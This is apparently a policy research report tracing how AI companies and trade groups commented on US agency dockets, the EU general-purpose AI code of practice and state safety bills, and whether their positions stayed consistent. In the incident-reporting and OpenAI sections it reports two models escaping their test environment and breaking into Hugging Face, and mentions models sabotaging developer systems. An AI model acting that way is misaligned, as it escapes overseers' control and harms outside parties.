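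IAPP lists the pressure on state laws among the plan's "new ideas", which it thought came mainly from the administration rather than the comments. Yet several of the biggest AI companies had asked for preemption. IAPP may have meant that the method was new, since the companies had asked for a law and the plan used federal money instead. Or a handful of letters from powerful companies may not have stood out among the 755. Counting letters is a poor way to find out which ones officials took seriously, though it describes the docket fairly.

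Congress had recently dropped a White House-backed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Conditions on federal funds were therefore about the most the administration could impose on its own, and it would probably have wanted them whatever OpenAI wrote.

The same problem affects most of the table. The President set the plan's aims in January, before anyone commented, and in February the Vice President gave a speech in Paris that put opportunity ahead of caution. OpenAI and Google both quoted that speech in their letters. The government evidently had some influence on the companies, which chose requests they expected the administration to like and described them in its language. When a sympathetic government then grants those requests, an observer can't tell whether the letters made any difference.

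A better test would be a request that went against the administration's inclinations. Anthropic's request for compulsory testing was one, and it failed. Requests to keep the AI Safety Institute may be an example of success. President Biden's administration had created the institute, and President Trump revoked the order that had given it much of its work. OpenAI suggested "reimagining" it and Anthropic wanted to preserve it. The government kept it and renamed it CAISI. By March 2026, according to Anthropic (2026), CAISI had tested several of Anthropic's models before release under a voluntary agreement. This arrangement is close to what OpenAI had proposed, but such agreements already existed under President Biden. Other people had also argued for keeping the institute.

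The plan did not mention copyright, although the subject worried nearly all of the individual commenters. The number of comments on a subject therefore did not determine whether the plan covered it.

### Agent security: what commenters wanted from government

In January 2026, CAISI asked a narrower, more technical question about the security of AI agents. It accepted comments until 9 March, and commenters knew that NIST planned only voluntary guidelines.

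Wallsten and Lam counted about 80 substantive filings, but the docket is probably much larger, because Amazon's letter is numbered 532 on Regulations.gov. Their list includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, but not Meta. Google wrote mainly about threats and security practices and said little about the policy question, so a coder would have to record "no position" for it on most of the issues below.

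In NIST's summary of the comments, Riggs and colleagues found wide agreement that agents bring new security threats, that worries about these threats are holding back adoption, and that ordinary cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. Commenters wanted the government to give guidance on implementation, help companies share information and promote standards, none of which would legally bind companies.

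Wallsten and Lam, reading the filings independently, found that the most common request was for NIST to extend its existing frameworks instead of building a new one. Amazon and Microsoft were among those asking for this. Trade associations pressed for voluntary, risk-based guidance that was not too prescriptive. Cybersecurity Dive likewise reported that industry groups wanted NIST to link any new guidance to its existing publications. Reusing a framework saves work for companies that already follow it and makes separate rules for agents less likely.

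Letters from a developer, the developers' joint body and a broader trade association show how far these requests went.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic titled one of its recommendations "Facilitation over prescription". It argued that agents are changing too fast for the government to mandate particular designs, and that any specific technical requirement would probably be too narrow or too vague. It wanted CAISI to develop ways to measure agent security, build realistic test environments that companies could reuse, and collect and share best practices and incident data.

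The letter comes closest to proposing a binding duty in its request on measurement, where Anthropic suggested that government could, "where appropriate", incorporate "measurement expectations into regulatory frameworks". A regulator could use that to require a bank, for example, to test its agents before relying on them. But Anthropic did not say which regulator, which companies or which tests, and "where appropriate" leaves it room to oppose almost any specific proposal.

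Anthropic's request for new definitions may matter more. NIST's definition of a cybersecurity incident covers events that happen "without lawful authority", but Anthropic pointed out that an agent can do harm while using only the permissions its user gave it. In its example, an agent barred from the personnel system works out employees' salaries from budget documents and offer letters it is allowed to read. Nobody has broken in, so the event may not count as an incident. According to Wallsten and Lam, Microsoft made a similar point. If Congress or an agency later required companies to report incidents, a wider definition would mean more reports, including from Anthropic.

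Anthropic also had more obvious interests at stake. It wanted CAISI to take observer or advisory roles in industry-led standards bodies, and gave as an example a foundation to which it had donated its own protocol for connecting agents to other software. It also warned that standards for identifying agents on the web could let "infrastructure intermediaries" block agents or charge them tolls by default, and argued that website owners should decide for themselves. This position is reasonable, but Anthropic sells agents that browse the web and would presumably have to pay some of the tolls.

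#### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum (2026) submitted a three-page letter thanking CAISI for developing voluntary guidelines and asking it to invest in research, technical guidance and methods for evaluating agents. It did not ask for any duties or object to any. The Forum speaks for competing developers and can probably say only what all of them accept, so a short, uncontroversial letter is to be expected and doesn't reveal much about any member.

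#### CCIA

CCIA (2026) wanted the government to define "what safety outcomes are required" and let companies decide how to achieve them. It compared this approach to performance-based rules in aviation. Those rules are binding, so on a generous reading CCIA accepted compulsory safety outcomes for AI agents.

The rest of the letter makes that reading doubtful. CCIA wrote that new laws should address only "demonstrable policy gaps", but it named none. It said that existing voluntary frameworks and consumer protection law provide a baseline. It also warned that mandatory public disclosures could give attackers a roadmap, an argument Google also made in 2025. Finally, it asked for a national privacy framework to avoid differing state requirements, which brought preemption into a docket about computer security.

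CCIA also wrote that human oversight "must be the fail-safe" for consequential or irreversible actions. The line comes from a description of good practice, and despite the word "must", CCIA never asked the government to require such oversight.

| Request | Anthropic | Frontier Model Forum | CCIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal work on testing and evaluation | Support | Support | Support |
| Voluntary guidance or best practices | Support | Support | Support |
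| Using government purchasing to reward secure systems | No position | No position | Support |
| A national rule in place of state rules | No position | No position | Support, for privacy |
| New binding duties | Names none, but open to measurement in regulation | No position | Names none, and wants new laws only for proven gaps |

None of the three asked for a specific binding duty, but this is weak evidence that they opposed one, because CAISI could not have imposed it. Some companies did call for mandatory rules in the autumn of 2026, but they did so elsewhere. Anthropic's softer tone also does not show that it had given up the testing duty it supported in 2025, which concerned national security risks from powerful models, not the everyday security of agents.

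#### When voluntary guidance starts to bind

Wallsten and Lam argue that voluntary frameworks "rarely stay voluntary in effect". A court may treat a NIST standard as the measure of reasonable care in a negligence suit, federal agencies may write it into their contracts, and insurers may require it before they sell a policy. CCIA's letter supports the argument, though CCIA may not have intended it to. CCIA asked the government to use its purchasing power to promote secure systems, which would put pressure on any company that wanted federal business. It also cited the Federal Trade Commission's explanation of how NIST's voluntary cybersecurity framework fits with the commission's enforcement of data security.

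If they are right, companies had good reason to care about the details of guidance they could legally ignore. Wallsten and Lam don't think one company could easily capture the process for now, because the commenters sell different parts of the technology and want different things. They worry more that NIST will choose one company's design, for example for agent identity, and every competitor will have to build around it.

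Wallsten and Lam say only ACT, an association of app developers, directly raised the effect on competition. ACT warned that guidance written with the largest cloud companies in mind could shut out small developers. But Anthropic's complaint about tolls and gatekeepers is also about competition, and it concerns the standard that Wallsten and Lam use as their main example. Cloudflare, which provides network services to websites, and the identity company Okta had asked for stronger ways to verify agents. The companies' letters conflict on this subject, so NIST's eventual choice should reveal more about their influence than another recommendation that nearly everyone had requested.

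## European consultations on the AI Act and its code of practice

The European Commission, which proposes the EU's laws, collects comments through a web portal called Have Your Say. Respondents usually fill in a questionnaire, often by choosing a number from 1 to 5. They can also add free text or attach a position paper, which is the closest European equivalent of a US comment letter. The Commission usually summarises the responses, but unlike a US agency, it has no duty to respond to every significant comment. Companies therefore have less reason to fill their papers with objections meant to support a later court challenge.

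A European comment is also further removed from the final law than a comment to BIS. BIS could have made its own proposal binding, but the Commission can only propose a law, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments then amend and adopt. Companies can lobby all three, and some also write to officials directly, as OpenAI did in a 2022 paper.

Fixed answers save researchers much of the work of coding letters, because respondents have already given their views as numbers. But the Commission chooses the questions, and respondents can't use a rating from 1 to 5 to say that they would support a rule if it were narrowed.

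### What businesses told the Commission in 2020

From February to June 2020, the Commission consulted the public on a white paper about regulating AI, a year before it proposed the AI Act. The consultation drew 1,216 submissions. In *AI Regulation in the European Union*, Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023) analysed 505 of them, after excluding 460 that did not identify the respondent, 119 from organisations outside the EU and 132 from private citizens.

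They built two scores for each respondent. The first averages six answers about how important certain concerns are, such as that AI may endanger safety or lead to discrimination. The second averages six answers about how important mandatory requirements are for training data, record-keeping, information about a system's purpose, accuracy, human oversight and liability. On both scales, 1 means "not important at all" and 5 means "very important".

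| Respondent | Submissions | Concern about AI | Importance of mandatory requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 201 | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic | 85 | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGO | 109 | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Other, including trade unions | 110 | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried than the other groups and less keen on mandatory requirements, and both differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. But businesses rated the requirements only about half a point lower than NGOs did, and the average business still rated them as important. Tallberg and colleagues describe businesses as favouring "lax" regulation, which is true only in comparison with the other groups.

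Businesses and NGOs differed most on human oversight, where businesses averaged about 4.05 and NGOs about 4.80. This fits what CCIA wrote six years later in its letter on agent security, where it praised human oversight as good practice without asking the government to require it.

Tallberg and colleagues also expected businesses and other groups to disagree more in countries with a stronger commercial AI sector. They report that the data support this for both scores, but in their regression table the effect is statistically significant only for concern. The evidence on technology companies is also unclear. In the text, they are described as less worried than other businesses, with weak statistical support, but an appendix table labels the two groups the other way round. Technology companies and other businesses did not differ reliably on mandatory requirements.

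Companies can give a requirement the same score while disagreeing about what it should contain. One question covered "clear liability and safety rules", which a company might rate highly because clear rules would limit what it could be sued for. In the free-text answers, CCIA's European branch warned that strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it wasn't careless, would have "a chilling effect on innovation". A researcher using only the scores could count companies that want more liability and companies that want less as supporters of the same rule.

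The study also provides little information about frontier developers. The Commission asked about AI in general, more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and only 52 of the 201 business respondents worked in technology. The study included developers based outside Europe only if they reported an office in the EU, although adding the other non-EU respondents did not change the main results.

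### Tracing a code back to a quotation

Position papers could provide what the scores leave out, if researchers had a reliable way to code thousands of them. In *Traceable by Design*, Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026) built a system that attaches a quotation to every code. They tested it on a consultation about the Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer protection law, which drew 4,325 responses between July and October 2025. About 94% were short web forms, and the rest included longer PDF documents.

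The system splits each PDF into paragraphs and treats each web form as a single passage. An AI model then names the topics in each passage and copies the shortest exact quotation that supports each one. The researchers set seven topics in advance, but the model can add a new one if none fits. A user who doubts a label can click through to the quotation, the paragraph and the original submission.

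The model produced 15,368 topic labels and 20,951 quotations. Of the quotations, 99.1% matched the source text exactly or nearly, and the model may have altered or invented the other 190 or so. A match shows only that the words appear in the submission. Bertaglia and colleagues leave systematically checking whether the labels are right to future work.

The system codes topics but not stances. A researcher could ask the model to label each quotation with an obligation and a stance, which would let readers quickly check a claim such as "Google opposes outside audits". The main danger is that the model reads one paragraph at a time. If a company writes "we support external testing" in one paragraph and "provided it remains voluntary" in the next, the model could record unqualified support and cite a genuine quotation as evidence.

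The filter that removes low-quality paragraphs also works badly on tables and itemised recommendations. Companies often put their specific requests there, so anyone coding their stances would need to check what the filter discarded.

### Drafting the code of practice

The AI Act became law in August 2024. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with "systemic risk", to assess and reduce those risks and to report serious incidents. A code of practice supplies the detail. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it complies.

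Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC). The European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that nearly 1,000 participants attended the opening meeting in September 2024 and that model developers had a separate workshop. The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and asked participants for written feedback on each. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports 354 responses on the first draft and 336 on the second.

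This process left better evidence of influence than the American RFIs did. Researchers can compare successive drafts, and in the second one the experts explained many of their changes and what participants had requested. However, the experts attributed the requests to groups such as "providers" (the developers) rather than to individual companies. Some advocacy groups published their own comments, but web searches found no submission from a frontier developer.

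### Three safety duties in successive drafts

The table shows how three of the duties changed. It omits the third draft because that draft's main change, discussed below, affected the whole code.

| Duty | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before release | "Sufficient independent expert testing" | Only for risks that may be new, or that the developer lacks the expertise to assess | Required, unless the model is about as safe as an existing one or no qualified evaluator is available |
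| Reporting serious incidents | "Without undue delay", including near-misses | "Without undue delay", with near-misses encouraged | Deadlines of two to 15 days |
| Safety report to the regulator | Before release | By the time of release | By the time of release, though the full version can sometimes follow up to 15 business days later |

#### Outside testing

*First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) proposed that outside experts test every model with systemic risk before release. Developers replied that there were too few good evaluators, that the tests might be unnecessary and onerous, and that the requirement could become a "de facto pre-approval regime". Some participants wanted outside testing to be entirely voluntary, while others wanted stricter requirements than the draft proposed.

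The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) proposed a compromise on outside assessment. A developer would need outside assessors only if it could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself. If it searched in good faith and found nobody suitable, it could do the assessment alone and explain why. It could also reject the assessors' conclusions if it recorded the disagreement in its safety report.

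These exceptions should help companies that are catching up more than the company in the lead, whose newest model is the least likely to resemble anything already on sale. The licence OpenAI suggested in 2023 would have worked similarly. The good-faith exception is more worrying because it is most likely to apply when a risk is so new that few people know how to test for it.

Technology industry bodies still complained about "burdensome" external risk assessments after the third draft appeared in March 2025, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The final code kept outside testing, with similar exceptions, so companies had narrowed the duty but had not made it voluntary.

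#### Incident reporting

Incident reporting was much less controversial. Participants generally supported it but wanted to know what counted as a serious incident and how to report one. The first draft also covered near-misses, in which a serious incident almost happens, while the second only encouraged developers to report them. The experts presented this change as fixing an inconsistency in the first draft, so it would be a mistake to count it as a victory for industry.

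The final code replaced "without undue delay" with specific deadlines. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), a developer has two days to report that its model is suspected of seriously disrupting critical infrastructure. It has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm, such as damage to property. Requests for clarity can therefore lead to a stricter duty, so researchers coding the comments shouldn't automatically treat such requests as resistance.

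#### The safety report

Under the first draft, developers would have sent a safety report to the Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, before releasing a model. Developers worried that this might imply they needed approval. The experts moved the deadline to the time of release and only encouraged companies to send the report two weeks earlier. They cited the complaint as the reason for the change, which is stronger evidence of influence than any match between letters and government reports in the American dockets.

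The change also made the duty less useful, because a regulator that receives a report on the day of release can't raise a concern before customers start using the model. The final code still requires developers to write the report before release, so they have to think through the risks in advance.

#### Notice of large training runs

Under the second draft, companies would estimate a model's computing power before training it, and notify the AI Office within two weeks if the estimate exceeded the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure BIS proposed. Developers also objected that there was no clear standard for making the estimate, a complaint that had come up in the BIS docket. The experts agreed to follow official guidance or best practice where it existed, but kept the notice requirement.

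#### Fewer measurable targets

The second draft contained performance indicators that would have made some duties easier to check. One would have given outside assessors access to a released model within 30 days of a formal request. The third draft removed them all. LexisNexis (2025) described this as a shift from prescriptive rules to "results-focused expectations". Companies can now choose the cheapest way to reach a goal, but the AI Office has to judge whether they have reached it.

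Civil society groups objected to other parts of the third draft. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) criticized the experts for making the assessment of privacy risks optional and leaving out environmental risks. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which took part in the drafting, thought the new version moved "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act", partly because it required less transparency.

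The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, defended regulating models directly. Its director compared general-purpose models to car engines, for which governments set safety standards instead of certifying each vehicle built around them. This is a good answer to Google's preference for sector regulators, as long as the danger comes from the model itself and not from how people use it.

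### Who signed

The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta had refused to sign. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

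Without the companies' submissions, nobody can directly check whether their signatures on the code match what they said in the consultation. The companies' 2025 letters to the White House are the best available substitute.

| Company | Code of practice | 2025 letter to the White House | Do they fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed in full | Supported compulsory testing for national security risks | Yes |
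| Microsoft | Signed in full | Preferred voluntary frameworks | Partly, since signing is voluntary but the Act is not |
| OpenAI | Signed in full | Wanted a voluntary partnership and relief from state safety laws | Partly |
| Google | Signed in full | Opposed broad disclosure and checks on model development | Poorly |
| Meta | Refused | Opposed state-level duties and controls on open weights | Yes |

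Google may have signed without changing its mind, since it had to comply with the AI Act either way and signing was probably easier. The European Commission (2025) promised signatories less paperwork and said it would focus its enforcement on whether they followed the code. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect smaller fines, and that the US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

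A signature is therefore good evidence that a company is willing to accept the code's duties, but much weaker evidence that it wanted them. Signing still commits a company to more than a supportive reply to an RFI does, because the AI Office can check whether the company complies.

A refusal to sign is also hard to interpret because the code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Meta said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act, which doesn't show whether it objected to outside testing in particular. Recording signatures as yes or no would also misrepresent xAI, which accepted every safety duty in the code but has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules.

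### The code in late 2026

The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and fine companies (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market when the rules began to apply.

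Shortly before the deadline, OpenAI publicly described how its safety and security work matched the code, according to *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent model developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In November, the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). An October issue reported criticism that enforcement was too slow and under-resourced.

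Companies have continued to bargain over the code's meaning since signing it. Signatories meet in a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to discuss how to apply the code consistently, which gives them a regular chance to argue for less demanding interpretations. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, examines how to interpret just one of the commitments, on who within a company is responsible for managing risk, and includes a detailed checklist for developers. Researchers who want to know what companies think of the code would therefore need to follow both the original consultation and the taskforce, whose discussions are probably harder to study than published letters.

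The wording on incidents has already mattered. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from "a company blog post". OpenAI already had a legal duty to report serious incidents, though the AI Office could not yet fine it for not reporting them. But the Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in might cause none of these. The code's rule that cybersecurity breaches must be reported within five days seems to fit better, but it may not cover models that a company is still testing before release.

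## Whether companies say the same thing elsewhere

AI companies also make their case to governments outside the dockets by meeting officials, testifying to legislatures, writing to governors about particular bills and publishing their own plans for regulation. Wei and colleagues cited press reports that companies support regulation less in private than in public, and comparing these sources can partly check that claim. But critics sometimes accuse a company of saying different things to different audiences on weak evidence, so the comparison needs a fairly strict definition of inconsistency.

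### A test for inconsistency

A company is inconsistent if it takes opposite positions on the same obligation in two places during the same period. Suppose a developer tells NIST in March that outside audits should be mandatory, then asks a state senator in April to delete an audit requirement from a bill. The developer is inconsistent if the bill required roughly the same audit it had described to NIST.

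If the two statements were three years apart, the developer may have changed its mind, and a researcher should check what changed and whether the developer explained it. If the bill called for a much harsher audit, the developer may have supported the goal but opposed that particular duty. For example, some trade associations accepted reporting to BIS but opposed doing so every quarter.

The test needs two judgement calls. The first is how long "the same period" lasts. Any cut-off is arbitrary, but six months seems reasonable for AI, and a shorter period makes sense after a major incident. The second is how to treat companies that prefer one level of government, as they often do. A developer can coherently support a federal audit rule and oppose an identical state one. But if Congress isn't close to passing anything, opposing the state rule has the same practical effect as opposing audits,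 so a coder should record the level of government alongside the stance.

### OpenAI in Brussels and Washington

The best-known accusation of inconsistency is *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME article based on documents the magazine obtained through freedom of information requests. The most important document is a seven-page white paper that OpenAI sent to EU officials in September 2022. The draft AI Act placed strict duties, such as traceability and human oversight, on "high-risk" systems, and OpenAI argued that its general-purpose models did not belong in that category. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," it wrote, though it accepted that customers could put the model to high-risk uses.

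OpenAI also made narrower requests. It wanted to scrap an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if its text or images could falsely pass as human work, and to rely instead on the Act's labelling duties. It wanted developers to be able to update a model for safety reasons without waiting for a long official assessment. It also wanted exemptions for some uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions for a person to check.

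In his May 2023 Senate testimony, Sam Altman asked for a licensing agency with the authority to "take that license away". Perrigo contrasts OpenAI's public calls for stronger guardrails with its lobbying in Brussels.

This contrast does not meet the test. The high-risk category would have covered GPT-3 and the image generator Dall-E 2, which OpenAI was already offering. The licence Altman proposed was for the most powerful systems, and OpenAI's letter to NTIA a month later limited the idea to future ones. OpenAI had also released ChatGPT between the two statements. Its spokesperson told TIME that the company had commented on the draft at policymakers' request, and that the Act had since "evolved substantially".

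OpenAI resisted duties that officials had drafted for its current products, but supported a licence, not yet drafted, for models that mostly did not exist. It also spent much of the white paper describing its own safety measures, which it called "industry-leading". Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now complained that OpenAI boasted about these measures but opposed making them "a regulatory floor". His complaint is a little unfair, because the high-risk label would have brought other duties too, and a company that follows a practice voluntarily can reasonably object to a legal category that requires much more.

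Altman came closer to contradicting himself in the same month as his testimony, when he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He soon withdrew the warning. He also said he had "a lot" of criticisms of the Act, but a coder could not record him as opposed to any of its duties without knowing which ones he meant.

### Letters on two California bills

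Letters about bills are easier to compare with comments on a proposed rule, because a bill contains written duties. Two important California bills are SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, and SB 53, a milder successor that he signed in September 2025.

SB 1047 would have required safety testing of some models before release. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI and other large technology companies fought the bill, arguing that it would chill the AI economy. A year earlier, OpenAI had suggested to NTIA that licence holders might have to assess a model's risks before releasing it. Too much time had passed to call this inconsistent, and OpenAI had been discussing a federal licence, but it still opposed a bill similar to what it had suggested.

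In an August 2024 letter to Newsom, quoted by techyes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". The amendments had replaced possible criminal penalties with civil ones and narrowed the attorney general's powers. The endorsement is hesitant but consistent with Anthropic's 2023 letter, in which the company favoured compulsory outside testing once good testers existed.

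SB 53 applies to developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Anthropic endorsed the bill. It thought that without a law, competition might tempt companies to cut back on safety and disclosure. It also pointed out that it and its main competitors already published similar frameworks. The bill would therefore have required fairly little change from Anthropic, so the endorsement seems sincere but is weak evidence of the company's commitment to safety.

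In August 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), he asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed a parallel framework, such as the EU's code of practice, or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. He said this would avoid duplicate and conflicting requirements. He did not name SB 53 or object to any particular duty.

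The letter's request would have exempted OpenAI itself from the state duties, because OpenAI had announced a week earlier that it would sign the EU code and already had an agreement with CAISI. Under the coding rule suggested earlier, that counts as opposition, though a quick reader could code the letter as "support if narrowed" because its tone is cooperative. OpenAI would still have had to follow the EU code, so it wasn't trying to escape all safety rules. The second route was much looser, because a company could have satisfied California with a voluntary federal agreement about national security tests, without necessarily publishing anything.

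Later descriptions of OpenAI's position differ. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported that the company lobbied against SB 53. The Next Web wrote that OpenAI did not support the bill until after Newsom signed it. In September 2026, OpenAI listed SB 53 among the laws that it "has supported". Nathan Calvin, who has followed OpenAI's work on the bill, found that claim "a little funny". The two reports and OpenAI's claim can all be true if the company changed its position after the signing, so a coder should record a date with each stance.

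### Trade associations and their members

Several trade associations resisted SB 53 more openly. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of September 2025, CCIA, the technology association TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it, while the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it outright. The analysis cautions that some groups may not have had time to update their positions after late amendments. But the opposition began before the last draft. In July, the Assembly had recorded largely the same opponents, including the California Chamber and a coalition of technology associations.

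Web searches found no membership lists showing which frontier developers belonged to these associations, or to SIIA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, when the groups filed their 2023, 2024 and 2026 docket letters. Association websites normally list only current members, which is a poor guide to past membership because companies join and leave. Archived copies of the websites and companies' own disclosures of the associations they fund would be better sources.

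Searches also found no frontier developer publicly rejecting one of the associations' docket letters. That silence is hard to interpret because a member may agree with the letter, may have lost an internal argument and decided not to mention it, or may have paid little attention to a minor filing.

Anthropic supported SB 53, while CCIA and TechNet wanted it changed. This counts as a member distancing itself from its association only if Anthropic belonged to one of them at the time. In June 2026, Google wrote that it had supported state laws requiring safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting, which are SB 53's main duties. If Google was a CCIA member in September 2025 and already supported the bill, it disagreed with CCIA. If it only supported the bill later, it may have been content to let CCIA argue for changes while the legislature could still make them.

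### OpenAI's change of position

By 2026 OpenAI was asking for duties that it had previously resisted.

| Date | Audience | What OpenAI wanted |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | White House | A voluntary federal partnership, with relief from state rules on frontier model security |
| August 2025 | Governor of California | An EU signature or federal agreement to count as compliance with state rules |
| May 2026 | Illinois | Compulsory outside audits, as in the state's SB 315 |
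| August 2026 | California | A stricter SB 53 that also covers models in training |
| August 2026 | Massachusetts legislators | Different AI language in their bill, closer to the Illinois version |
| September 2026 | Congress and the public | Compulsory national rules, with states acting until Congress does |

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI called for federal requirements on testing, independent assessment, security and incident reporting. It also wanted companies to be required to monitor their models for misalignment, meaning behaviour that violates human intentions or established limits. Lehane wrote that OpenAI had reconsidered some bills "in light of the recent jump in capabilities".

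The difference between OpenAI's positions in 2025 and 2026 is therefore best described as an acknowledged change of mind. Events partly support OpenAI's explanation. In July 2026 its models broke into Hugging Face without triggering SB 53's reporting rules, and in August it asked California to close that gap. However, OpenAI had endorsed compulsory audits in Illinois by May, before the break-in. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026) gives a more tactical explanation, that OpenAI turned to the states as a backup because the industry's push for friendly federal legislation was failing.

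OpenAI may also gain from stricter rules, though a self-interested motive would not make its position inconsistent. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the changes OpenAI wanted in California could create a "moat" by raising competitors' costs, though he thought the protections might be needed anyway. SB 53's revenue threshold limits this problem, since a small start-up would remain exempt unless California extended the law. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes experts who thought OpenAI and Anthropic were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight ahead of stock market listings. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

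OpenAI still ultimately wants a single national standard. In return, it offered voluntary cooperation in 2025 and compulsory duties in 2026, and the second offer is much better for the public. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) describes the company's state campaign as "reverse federalism", in which similar state laws lay the groundwork for a national standard. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, examined the federal blueprint that OpenAI published in June 2026 and found that it specified preemption "far more fully" than the testing methods, thresholds and assessors on which the system would depend.

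#### The Massachusetts bill

In 2026, OpenAI came closest to failing the test over audits in Massachusetts. In letters to legislators in August, it objected to the AI language in a state bill, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Weeks later, in September, Lehane wrote of the same bill that OpenAI supported "independent audits in the frontier safety legislation under consideration in Massachusetts".

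OpenAI's letters don't quite contradict Lehane's September post, because they suggested a requirement similar to the one in Illinois, whose law requires third-party audits. OpenAI evidently supported an audit duty but disliked this version, so "support if narrowed" fits. Lehane's sentence is accurate if read closely, since he endorsed the audits and not the bill. But anyone who read only his post could easily have thought that OpenAI backed the whole bill, as Anthropic did.

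#### When the endorsement comes

In the September post, OpenAI backed four California bills on subjects including AI auditors and safeguards against biological threats. The legislature had already passed all four, and *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Newsom had signed two of them the day before. OpenAI's support came too late to change any legislator's vote and could at most encourage Newsom to sign the other two.

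OpenAI's August request to strengthen SB 53 is better evidence, because the company asked for duties that nobody had yet imposed on it. But it made the request in the last days of the legislative session, when it was unclear whether legislators had time to act. It also defined the incidents to monitor fairly narrowly, as conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. An incident in which a model sabotaged only its own developer's systems would apparently not qualify, although OpenAI wanted stronger internal security too.

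### Google, Microsoft and Meta

In *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Tech Policy Press, November 2026), Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues compared Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They thought the most consequential disagreement was about whether to slow down or stop frontier development. For example, Anthropic wanted a body that could control model releases, while Meta rejected review before release.

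The comparison is a convenient guide to what companies say in their own publications, but it does not cover dockets. It uses three documents from Anthropic, two from OpenAI and one from each of the others, which affects the results. Pielemeier and colleagues describe OpenAI as not addressing whether the government should be able to halt a release. They used its general policy agenda and its July essay, but not its September post, which called for shared standards on when development should "slow or stop". By August, Lehane also wanted a national law to include a pause mechanism, according to The Next Web.

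#### Google

Google told NTIA in 2023 that it did not want a "Department of AI", and in 2025 it objected to checkpoints on model development. In June 2026, Google proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization" (FARO) in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*. Frontier model developers would be its members and fund it, and a federal agency would supervise it. Google compared it to bodies such as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes and enforces binding rules for US brokers.

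Before releasing a materially new frontier model, a company would attest to FARO that it had followed its own published safety framework and applied appropriate testing standards. Auditors would check once a year whether it had followed the framework, looking only at a predefined set of documents. The company could address their findings before they finalised the report, which would go to FARO confidentially. Once better standards existed, FARO could require audits of the models themselves.

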